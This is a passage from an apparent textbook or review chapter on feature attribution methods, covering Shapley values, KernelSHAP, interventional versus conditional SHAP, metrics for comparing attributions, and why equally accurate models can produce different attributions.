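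The results depend on how far the variations spread. In the earlier one-input example, where the output stops rising at x = 1, LIME gives a score near zero at x = 2 if all the variations stay close to 2, and a positive score if some fall below 1. The method doesn't determine how wide the spread should be. Because the variations are random, the coefficients also contain estimator noise.

### Shapley values

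Occlusion removes each feature only when all the others are present. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule, which he devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members, also considers every smaller group. For an attribution, the members are the features, and a coalition S is a set of features whose values the analyst knows. The value of a coalition, v(S), is the average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary. For the refused applicant, the eight coalitions have these values:

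| Known features | v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| History | 0.50 |
| Debts | 0.25 |
| Guarantor | 0.75 |
| History and debts | 0 |
| History and guarantor | 0.50 |
| Debts and guarantor | 0.50 |
| All three | 0 |

Someone who knows only that her debts are high would expect a refusal if her history is long and an even chance of approval if it is short, which averages 0.25. Learning that she has a guarantor raises the expected output by 0.25 if nothing else is known, and by 0 if her history is known already. The effect of a feature therefore depends on which features come before it. Shapley's rule averages over every possible order:

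| Order | History | Debts | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, debts, guarantor | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| History, guarantor, debts | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Debts, history, guarantor | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Debts, guarantor, history | −0.50 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Guarantor, history, debts | −0.25 | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Guarantor, debts, history | −0.50 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.375 | +0.125 |

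The scores add up to −0.5, which is exactly the difference between her output and the average. The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same features come before feature i:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S without i, and d is the number of features. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 when it contains one. For the guarantor, this gives 1/3 × 0.25 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.25 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.125.

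Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency is the completeness property from the previous section, which requires the scores to add up to the full difference. Symmetry gives equal scores to two features that add the same amount to every coalition. The null-player axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes a coalition's value. Additivity means that the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of their separate scores. Averaging the outputs of two networks therefore averages their Shapley values, as long as the reference sample stays the same.

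These axioms determine how to divide v but leave the choice of v open, and most disputes about Shapley values in machine learning are about that choice.

### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and the cost of exact scores

Every extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, 20 have more than a million, and a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶. Shortcuts exist for some kinds of model but not for networks in general, so software has to estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions.

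KernelSHAP, from the 2017 paper in which Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, turns the problem into a linear regression. It first chooses a set of coalitions. For each coalition, it builds artificial inputs by taking the known features from the applicant and the remaining features from a case in a reference sample. It runs the model on these inputs and averages the outputs to estimate v(S). Finally, it fits a linear function with one coefficient per feature, and the coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. The fit must match v exactly for the empty and the full coalition. A coalition of s features gets the weight

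(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.

With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. With three features, all six intermediate coalitions have the same weight, and the regression returns exactly the scores in the table. LIME can use the same kind of on-off regression. However, its weights usually depend on how close a variation is to the original case, so its coefficients are not generally Shapley values.

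KernelSHAP estimates are noisy because they depend on which coalitions and which reference cases are chosen. Bilodeau and colleagues used about 500 coalitions and 100 reference cases, which requires about 50,000 model evaluations per explained prediction. An analyst comparing two networks can use the same coalitions and reference cases for both, so that some of the noise cancels.

Another approach samples orders instead of coalitions. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes an algorithm by Castro and co-workers that picks a random order, adds the features one by one, records each change in v, and averages each feature's changes over many orders. In the loan example, the guarantor's contribution is 0 in half of the orders and 0.25 in the other half. With 100 random orders, the guarantor's estimated score is typically off by about 0.0125, a tenth of its true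 value.

TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to avoid sampling coalitions. A tree divides inputs among a limited number of leaves, so the algorithm can compute each leaf's contribution to all coalitions together, in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Many comparisons of attributions between training runs use tree models for this reason. If the reference data stay fixed, any difference between two TreeSHAP attributions comes from the models. The algorithm does not work for neural networks.

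Estimates can also rank features differently from exact scores. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's estimates with exact scores for small logical models and found that the rankings almost never matched. The reference distribution may account for some of the mismatch, because their exact calculation gave every input the same probability, while SHAP averages over a sample the user supplies.

### Two meanings of "removed"

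In the loan example, the features are independent, so knowing one of them says nothing about the others. Real features are rarely independent, and analysts then have to choose between two definitions of v. Interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, fills in the unknown features from the reference sample without regard to the known ones. Conditional SHAP fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones. In symbols, the two definitions are

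interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The function f = x₁ shows the difference. Let x₁ and x₂ be jointly Gaussian with correlation r, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The function does not depend on x₂, but x₂ still carries information about x₁, whose expected value given x₂ is r·x₂.

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
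| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | 0 | r·x₂ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

With two features, a feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. Under the interventional definition, x₂ adds nothing in either position, so x₁ gets the whole score. Under the conditional definition, x₂ adds r·x₂ when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it gets r·x₂/2 and x₁ gets x₁ − r·x₂/2. If r = 0.8, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.5, the conditional scores are 0.4 for x₁ and 0.6 for x₂, so x₂ ranks first even though the function never uses it.

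The case for the interventional definition is that an attribution should describe the model. A lender checking whether its network uses a certain input needs that input to score zero if the network ignores it. The interventional definition guarantees this and is much easier to compute, since the conditional one requires the distribution of the unknown features for every coalition. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but used the interventional version in their experiments because it was more tractable, and that the interventional version remains the most common implementation.

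The disadvantage of the interventional approach is that it runs the model on feature combinations that may never occur, such as the applicant's income with someone else's debt-to-income ratio. Training does little to constrain a network's outputs on such inputs. Two networks may therefore give the same output for every realistic applicant and still get different interventional scores, because their outputs differ on unrealistic ones.

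Conditional SHAP depends only on the model's behaviour on realistic inputs. Suppose r = 1, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. If one training run produces f = x₁ and another produces g = x₂, the two models agree on every realistic input. Conditional SHAP gives each feature half of the score in both models, whereas interventional SHAP gives the whole score to x₁ in f and to x₂ in g. Conditional scores can also reveal a proxy. If a lender's network uses postcodes but not ethnicity, an auditor who adds ethnicity to the list of features may find that ethnicity gets a substantial conditional score, but that score would not show whether the network used ethnicity directly.

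However, conditional SHAP does not remove disagreement between training runs when the correlation is imperfect. With r = 0.8, x₁ still has the larger mean absolute score in f, and x₂ still has the larger one in g. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports more generally that switching to conditional SHAP does not stabilize the rankings of correlated features that have equal causal effects. A later section discusses this problem.

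The interventional definition is the better default for auditing what a particular network does with its inputs. The conditional definition suits questions about what a person's characteristics reveal about the prediction she is likely to receive. Switching between them can reverse a ranking of features even if the model stays the same, so an attribution that doesn't specify its definition is hard to interpret.

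### Can a score predict what happens if the feature changes?

A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what would happen if she earned more or owed less. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of models, we cannot reliably answer even the simplest version of this question using SHAP or integrated gradients.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. Conditional SHAP is not linear, because it gives x₂ a score when f = x₁, and Bilodeau and colleagues left it to future work. The theorem also does not cover the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME.

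The theorem concerns what the model does when one feature moves a limited distance from its current value. A user has to decide between two possibilities, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls, and may apply any decision rule to the attribution. Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of correctly accepting the first possibility, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of correctly detecting the second. The theorem states that

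specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin instead of using the attribution gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. The result rules out two common inferences: that a positive score means raising the feature would raise the output, and that a score of zero means changing the feature would not change the output.

The proof works because a complete score also depends on the model's behaviour at the reference, far from the applicant. With one feature, completeness requires its score to equal f(x) − f(x′). Take an input of 0 and a reference of 2, and consider two models. The first rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 at x = 2. The second falls from 0 to −1, then climbs back to 0. Both models output 0 at the input and at the reference, so both get a score of 0, although a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Changing the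 slope between 1 and 2 can produce any other score without affecting the behaviour near 0. Linearity extends the construction to many features.

This construction needs reference data outside the region of interest and a model class flexible enough to contain such bent functions. ReLU networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not. For a linear model with coefficient w, the SHAP score is w times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so a user who knows that difference can recover w.

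Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks are much better behaved than the worst case. They trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and calculated attributions for 20 test cases per network. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution had correctly predicted the direction of the output's change, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

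The experiment on direction is weaker evidence than the theorem. It assumed that a high score means raising the feature would raise the output, which is false even for a linear model. If a feature's weight w is positive, its SHAP score is negative for everyone below the average, so about half of the predictions will be wrong when the data are symmetric. This may also explain why integrated gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its mean, because no value lies below the minimum. The applicant refused by network A had a positive score for low income, but a sensible reader would not conclude that a higher income would increase her risk. The theorem is stronger because it holds even if the user takes her income and the reference into account.

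The theorem is a worst-case result, which leaves some room to defend SHAP. A lender that restricts its network, for instance by requiring the predicted risk never to rise with income, excludes the models the proof relies on. Defenders can also reply that Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and a reference value among the features, and were never meant to predict the effect of a change. This describes the mathematics fairly, but people do use the scores to predict such effects. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

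The theorem is about what users can infer from methods that have both completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues incorrectly summarise it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs instead. They calculate that about 20,000 random evaluations would detect a network's response to ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This assumes that the output changes no faster than the inputs, and that the user wants to detect a change of more than 1% in the output when the features change by up to 5%. The test takes fewer evaluations than one of their SHAP explanations. For a single applicant with a specific plan, the lender can get the new prediction from one evaluation, with an income of $4,000 and a ratio of 40%.

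Scores can also be designed for the decision they are meant to support. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, 2024) uses Shapley values to choose which features to change to reach a desired outcome. Across four datasets and twelve models, the method achieved the same effects as existing counterfactual explanations with 26–45% as many feature changes.

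### Credit for features that cannot matter

The guarantor's score of +0.125 is odd because the applicant's long history and high debts are enough for the lender to refuse her, with or without a guarantor. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values ensure the prediction. Her history and debts form the only such set, so the guarantor is irrelevant despite its nonzero Shapley value.

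In the loan example, the irrelevant feature at least ranks last. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a smaller example in which it ranks first:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), the output is 1, and only a change in x₁ can alter it. With all four inputs equally likely, v is 0.75 for the empty coalition, 1 for x₁ alone, 1.25 for x₂ alone and 1 for both. Learning x₁ raises the expected output by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, while the irrelevant x₂ gets 0.25.

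*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes the same problem in a continuous function of two real-valued features, so having a continuous output, as neural networks do, does not rule it out.

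The features in these examples are independent, so interventional and conditional SHAP give the same scores. The scores are wrong by this standard because v averages over inputs that differ from the applicant's in the relevant features. A guarantor helps people with short histories, and the applicant's guarantor gets a positive score even though her history is long.

Whether this is an error depends on the question being asked. The guarantor raises the expected output when the applicant's history is unknown, and Shapley values correctly average such changes. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading if it breaks the rule that irrelevant features, and only those, get zero. SHAP was not designed to follow that rule. The rule is also strict, because a feature counts as relevant even if it affects the outcome in only one rare combination of feature values. Still, if an applicant wants to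 know why she was refused, a zero for the only feature that could have changed the output is a poor answer.

### Repairing the game

Huang and Marques-Silva originally concluded that Shapley values were inadequate for explanation. The later papers with Létoffé blame the choice of v and keep Shapley's rule. Their main proposal is

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

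In the loan example, v is 1 only for coalitions that contain both history and debts. Whichever of the two comes second in an order gets the full credit, so each scores 0.5 and the guarantor scores 0. In the two-feature table, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. The new scores depend only on which inputs lead to the same decision, so two training runs that make identical decisions on every possible input would get identical scores, even if their predicted probabilities differ.

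The guarantee is hard to check. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Any score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features is at least as hard to compute for those classifiers. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) proposes a variant that gives partial credit to coalitions that rule out some of the ways to change the prediction. This variant can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees.

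A repair that needs less computation replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction is the same as the applicant's and 0 if it is different, then runs ordinary SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues tested this in 2024 on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the inputs, and the modified version did so for none. The modification does not help when the output is already yes or no. In the loan example, it only reverses the signs, and the guarantor's SHAP value is −0.125.

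For larger models, Marques-Silva and colleagues built nuSHAP, which estimates the new scores from random orders. It checks whether any case in a given sample has the same values for a coalition's features but a different prediction, rather than whether the coalition guarantees the prediction for all possible inputs. This is fast, but it describes the sample and not necessarily the model. In data with hundreds of features, the values of a few features may be enough to single out one case. Those features would then count as guaranteeing the prediction, because no other case in the sample shares their values.

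A comparison of the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP covered ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.84 on a flower dataset with four features, 0.37 on a dataset about adults' incomes, 0.05 on an insurance dataset with 85 features, and 0 on the digits. The 2026 overview describes this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the smallest datasets but fair for the largest. The comparison shows that the two definitions often rank features differently for the same model, but it can't show which ranking is more useful because each tool estimates a different quantity.

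## Measuring how far two attributions agree

The similarity score in the comparison of nuSHAP with SHAP is one of many ways to reduce two attributions to a single number. The choice matters, because the same two attributions can get 0.8 on one measure and 0 on another. Brunet and colleagues illustrate their own measures with an invented pair of attributions for one person:

| Feature | Model 1 | Model 2 |
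|---|---|---|
| x₁ | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| x₂ | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| x₃ | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| x₄ | −0.1 | +0.3 |

### Comparing whole rankings

Rank correlations compare the order of all the features, whatever the gaps between their scores. By absolute score, the order is x₃, x₂, x₁, x₄ in model 1 and x₂, x₃, x₁, x₄ in model 2. Spearman's correlation uses the difference dᵢ between each feature's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

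where n is the number of features and no scores are tied. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Here x₂ and x₃ have each moved one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Kendall's correlation counts pairs of features:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Only one of the six pairs has changed order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

The top feature has changed and one of the top three has reversed its sign, yet the Spearman correlation is still as high as 0.8. Ranking by signed scores also happens to give 0.8, but because x₁ and x₄ have changed places.

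The problem gets worse with more features. With 30 features, reversing the order of the top five still leaves a Spearman correlation of 0.99. But if two models rank the top five identically and the other 25, which have tiny scores, in random order, the correlation averages only 0.42. Rank-biased overlap reduces this problem by comparing the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, giving less weight to the longer lists.

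### Comparing the features people look at

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. For 21 of them, the set of top features was the most critical information. Most also looked at the signs and the order, but 24 thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. The researchers therefore designed measures that leave out the size of the scores. Top-k agreement is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two attributions have in common:

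top-k agreement = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / k,

where T₁ and T₂ are the two sets of features. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both attributions. Rank agreement counts it only if it has the same position.

Brunet and colleagues use two yes-or-no measures. Signed set disagreement is 0 if both top-k lists contain the same features with the same signs, in any order, and 1 otherwise. Contradicting direction of contribution is 1 if any feature in either list has opposite signs in the two attributions, and 0 otherwise. The example gives:

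| k | Top-k agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Signed set disagreement | Contradicting direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The average signed set disagreement over all pairs of near-equivalent models estimates the probability that a person's list would change if the lender switched models. It is sensitive to near-ties, since a tiny change in scores can swap the third and fourth features and move the disagreement from 0 to 1. A tiny change is less likely to produce a contradiction, because a feature with a score near zero rarely makes the list.

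### From two runs to many

With many training runs, an auditor can measure how often a pair of features switches order. The flip rate p is the share of runs in which the pair appears in the less common order, so it cannot exceed 50%. If income ranks above the debt-to-income ratio in 90 runs out of 100, the flip rate is 10%.

Two independent runs disagree more often than the flip rate p. The first run has the common order and the second the rare one with probability (1 − p)p, and the reverse is equally likely, so the runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For a flip rate of 10%, this is 18%. Caraker and colleagues report the flip rate in a survey of datasets and the share of disagreeing pairs of runs in a simulation, so readers have to check which measure a figure uses.

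The formula also implies that the expected Kendall's τ between two independent runs is 1 minus four times the average of p(1 − p) over all pairs of features, where p is a pair's flip rate. If every pair has a flip rate of 10%, the expected τ is 0.64.

With only a handful of runs, it is easy to miss that the order of two features changes from run to run. If both orders are equally likely, five runs will all give the same order one time in 16.

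Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, looked for a single number to summarise the word scores from 100 French text classifiers. The classifiers differed only in their random seeds, and their accuracies did not differ significantly. One candidate was a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the variance of the words' mean scores by the average variance of a word's score across runs.

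This ratio can be the same for very different sets of attributions. If two runs score three words (2, 3, 4) and (0, 1, 2), they rank the words identically. Runs that score them (2, 1, 4) and (0, 3, 2) have the same mean score for each word and the same signal-to-noise ratio, but their Spearman correlation is −0.5.

Bogaert and colleagues prefer to correlate each run with the average attribution. They compute the average from 90% of the runs and compare it with the other 10%, so that no run contributes to its own benchmark. This correlation has the opposite weakness, since it does not change if one run's scores are all higher by a constant. It also gives higher values than correlating two runs directly. If the runs share a common pattern plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.8 with the average corresponds to only 0.64 between two runs.

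### Comparing heatmaps

For images, researchers often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which began as a measure of image quality. It moves a small window across both maps and calculates at each position

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)],

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean values in the window, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances, σ₁₂ the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. The result is the average over all windows, and it is 1 for identical maps.

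SSIM depends on brightness and contrast as well as pattern. If every value in one map is double the value in the other, the pixels have the same ranking in both, but SSIM is about 0.64 because the brightness and contrast terms are each about 0.8. Analysts can first rescale both maps to the same range, but then one extreme pixel can darken the rest of its map and lower the score.

Watson and co-workers avoid such formulas by training a classifier to tell two models' attributions apart, as the section on clinical models describes.

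### What to hold fixed

A difference between two attributions is evidence of a difference between models only if everything else stayed the same.

The first choice in measuring agreement is which test inputs to use. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on breast cancer data, each with its own split into training and test cases. Of 435 pairs of features, 162 had flip rates above 10%. When all the models shared the same training and test cases and only the seed varied, the number fell by more than a third, to 102. They attribute the drop to the test cases, but the training cases had also varied before, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

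The reference inputs and any sampled coalitions must match too. Brunet and colleagues used the same 100 reference inputs and the same sampled coalitions for every model. Two models with identical outputs everywhere would then get identical attributions, so none of the measured differences came from sampling alone.

The two attributions must also explain the same output. If one analyst explains the probability of default and another the probability of repayment, every sign reverses, and a measure of contradictions will show total disagreement about the same model. A similar problem arises when each attribution explains the class its own network predicts and the networks predict different classes. Some studies explain the probability and others the raw score from which the network calculates it, and SHAP can rank features differently for the two.

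Bogaert and colleagues kept only texts that all 100 models put in the same class. This makes the comparison cleaner, but selecting cases by their predictions can make agreement look higher than it is across all cases. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) used Kendall's W, which summarises agreement among any number of rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, to compare models of street scenes. When only correctly predicted cases were included, W rose from 0.32 to 0.40 for one type of model and from 0.07 to 0.14 for the other. A study that selects cases in this way should report agreement for both the selected cases and the full set.

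Finally, the features need the same units and grouping. Gradients change if each training run rescales income differently. An occupation encoded as 20 yes-or-no columns may take up several places in a top-five list. For measures that use the size of the scores, analysts can divide each attribution by the sum of its absolute scores, so that a model with more extreme predictions does not look different for that reason alone. This works badly when the sum is near zero, because the division magnifies noise.

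### How much agreement to expect anyway

An agreement score should be compared with the score that two unrelated attributions would get by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on COMPAS, a dataset with seven features about criminal defendants. Any two lists of five of those features share at least three. Random lists share 3.6 on average, which is a top-k agreement of 0.71, but their rank agreement averages only 0.14. The methods in the study scored higher on top-k agreement than on rank agreement, as random lists would.

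The floor also depends on the number of models. For m unrelated rankings, Kendall's W averages 1/m. A value of 0.07 is therefore chance agreement for 14 models, but slightly better than chance for 100.

Attributions can agree far more than chance would predict just because the same features dominate for most inputs. If income ranks first for nine applicants out of ten, the attributions for two unrelated applicants will usually have the same top feature. A stricter baseline is therefore the agreement between one model's attributions for different inputs. Suppose two networks' attributions for the same applicant have an average Spearman correlation of 0.80, while one network's attributions for different applicants have an average of 0.75. The two networks' attributions agree on which features generally matter, but there is little evidence that they agree on anything specific to the individual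 applicant.

Heatmaps have the same problem because most photographs show the main object near the centre. A network with random weights is another useful baseline, since some methods trace an image's edges regardless of what the network has learned.

### Different methods on one model

Much of the earlier research on disagreement kept the model fixed and varied the method. Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to models of tabular data, news text and images. On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the plain gradient disagreed strongly with integrated gradients. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. On images, the correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, and 0.001 between integrated gradients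 and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

The pattern on COMPAS is consistent with the methods' definitions. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity near the input, whereas gradient times input and integrated gradients measure contributions relative to a reference. Later work generalizes this point. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, reference, path and perturbation distribution. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods remove features and handle interactions, and searches for regions of the data where the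 explanations agree.

Most of the 2022 results therefore show that the methods answer different questions. They show little about whether any one method is reliable, and they don't show what happens when the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes changing the method from changing the model, and varies the model while requiring the models to agree in their predictions.

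### Reruns on one fixed model

Two attributions from the same model and method can still differ because of estimator noise. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated this noise from the effects of training by using separate seeds for the model and SHAP. With the model fixed, they explained each test case five times and compared all ten pairs of reruns. Each rerun normally drew 100 new reference inputs from the training data.

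They did this for three kinds of tree-based model and two kinds of neural network, on two credit datasets, one on diabetes and one on incomes. For one of the networks, FT-Transformer, they report how often KernelSHAP's top feature changed:

| Dataset | Features | Test cases | Pairs of reruns with different top features | Cases where the five reruns did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
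| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On Give Me Some Credit, KernelSHAP's budget was large enough to evaluate all 1,024 coalitions, so the likely cause is the choice of reference inputs. On a heart dataset with 278 features, the top feature differed in 34–38% of pairs, and the set of top three features differed in 78–84%.

Average agreement can hide individuals whose explanations change a lot between reruns, even when the model's prediction is confident. FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk, but no feature was among her top three in more than three of the five reruns, and the size of her loan ranked anywhere from first to sixth. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five reruns.

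How much the attributions appeared to agree depended heavily on the measure. Hwang and colleagues also calculated the Euclidean distance between the attributions, the square root of the summed squared differences in score. They compared it with the distance expected if the same total score were divided among the features at random. With at least 100 reference inputs, no more than 0.2% of comparisons exceeded the expected distance, even where the top features often changed.

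For rankings, their benchmark was the expected distance between two scrambled copies of a common order. The benchmark added little for the sets of top features. When they varied k, the threshold was so low that any change in the set exceeded it, so those results measure only how often the set changed.

Hwang and colleagues also tested better ways to choose the reference inputs. Using 1,600 instead of 100 on Give Me Some Credit reduced the share of pairs with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%. Using all the training data almost eliminated the disagreement on Diabetes. On German Credit, 9–13% of pairs still differed for the neural networks under most selection methods, because KernelSHAP was sampling from the 65,536 possible coalitions.

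Compress Then Explain, a method that selects a small sample to represent the full data, reduced how often the top feature changed on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9% to 32.0%, but slightly increased it on the two smaller datasets. Using cluster centres as reference inputs made reruns much more consistent but, in many settings, less accurate when compared with results from the full training data. Fixing the random seed has a similar limitation, because it reproduces one estimate exactly, including its error.

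These results may overstate the problem for tree models, because Hwang and colleagues used general-purpose estimators for all five model types. An analyst with a tree model could use TreeSHAP instead.

They also compared rerunning SHAP with retraining the model. Retraining generally changed the attributions more on German Credit and Diabetes, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two large datasets. On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that differences between neural networks far outweighed KernelSHAP noise (a later section describes their experiment). Which source matters more evidently depends on the data and the estimator's settings, so a study that changes the training and SHAP seeds together can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

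## Why equally accurate models can give different attributions

Test accuracy depends only on a network's outputs for the test cases, but an attribution also depends on its outputs for other inputs. A gradient uses points very close to the input being explained, integrated gradients uses the line from a baseline input to that input, and SHAP uses mixtures of its features with those of other examples. Two networks can therefore agree on every test case and still have different attributions.

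### Accuracy leaves the slopes free

Adding a tiny ripple, 0.001·sin(1000x), to a model f(x) with one feature changes the output by at most 0.001, which would hardly ever affect accuracy. But the slope changes by cos(1000x), which can be anything from −1 to 1. If the slope of f was 0.5, the new slope can be positive or negative depending on the exact value of x. A score that compares x with a distant reference changes by at most 0.002, because it equals the difference between two outputs.

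Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that a binary classifier's labels do not determine its gradients away from the decision boundary, the border between the two classes. Suppose a classifier assigns one of two classes according to whether its score h(x) is above or below zero, and let g be any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function. For any small distance ε, a second classifier exists that gives every input the same label as the first but has the same gradient as g at every input more than ε/2 from the boundary.

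The construction starts with g as the new score and adds constants to it, which does not change its gradient. In regions where the original label is positive, it adds a constant large enough to keep the score above zero. In the other regions, it subtracts a constant large enough to keep the score below zero. The score then jumps at the boundary, so within ε/2 of the boundary the construction multiplies it by 2d/ε, where d is the distance to the boundary. This makes both sides meet at zero.

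For example, suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, range from 0 to 1, and the label is positive when x₁ is above 0.5. One model can classify inputs by the sign of x₁ − 0.5, which has gradient (1, 0). Another can use the sign of a score that equals x₂ + 0.1 on the positive side and x₂ − 1.1 on the negative side, except in a thin strip around x₁ = 0.5 where it changes from one to the other. Outside that strip, the second model's gradient is (0, 1), so its saliency map for almost any input would highlight only x₂, even though the label depends entirely on x₁.

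Real training is unlikely to produce anything this extreme. The theorem preserves the labels but not the scores. Black and colleagues suggest that models with identical predictions will probably have similar loss, but the construction doesn't guarantee it. In the example, the borderline input (0.52, 1) gets a score of 1.1, while the clear case (0.99, 0) gets only 0.1. Most classifiers train on a loss that depends on predicted probabilities, which would penalise such misplaced confidence. The new score must also change steeply at the boundary. If ε = 0.02 and x₂ = 0.5, it climbs from −0.6 to 0.6 as x₁ moves from 0.49 to 0.51, a slope of 60. Training that starts with small weights, and often penalises large ones, is unlikely to produce so steep a slope. The theorem proves that such classifiers exist, but it doesn't give the probability that a random seed leads to one.

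Attribution methods also differ in how sensitive they are to differences between models. Integrated gradients follows a path from the reference (0.1, 0.4) to the input (0.9, 0.8) that crosses the steep change in the score, so x₁ gets about 1.2 of the 1.6 difference in score and x₂ gets about 0.4. The gradient at the input gives x₁ no attribution.

Brunet and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in trained networks. They trained 200 small networks on artificial data with two features, varying only the seed, and kept the best 3%, whose validation accuracy ranged from 93.3% to 93.6%. Around a given input, these networks could differ in their output, their gradient, or the distance to the nearest decision boundary, and each could vary without the others. At one input, the networks gave nearly the same probability, but their gradients pointed in very different directions.

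The same was true of two of the three real datasets on credit and insurance, where the models' disagreement about a person's probability had almost no correlation with their agreement about her top five features (between −0.17 and 0.23). On the third, more disagreement about the probability went with less agreement about the features (−0.34 to −0.58). An auditor who sees that retrained networks give an applicant the same probability therefore can't assume that the networks also have the same top features for her.

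### Correlated features can replace each other

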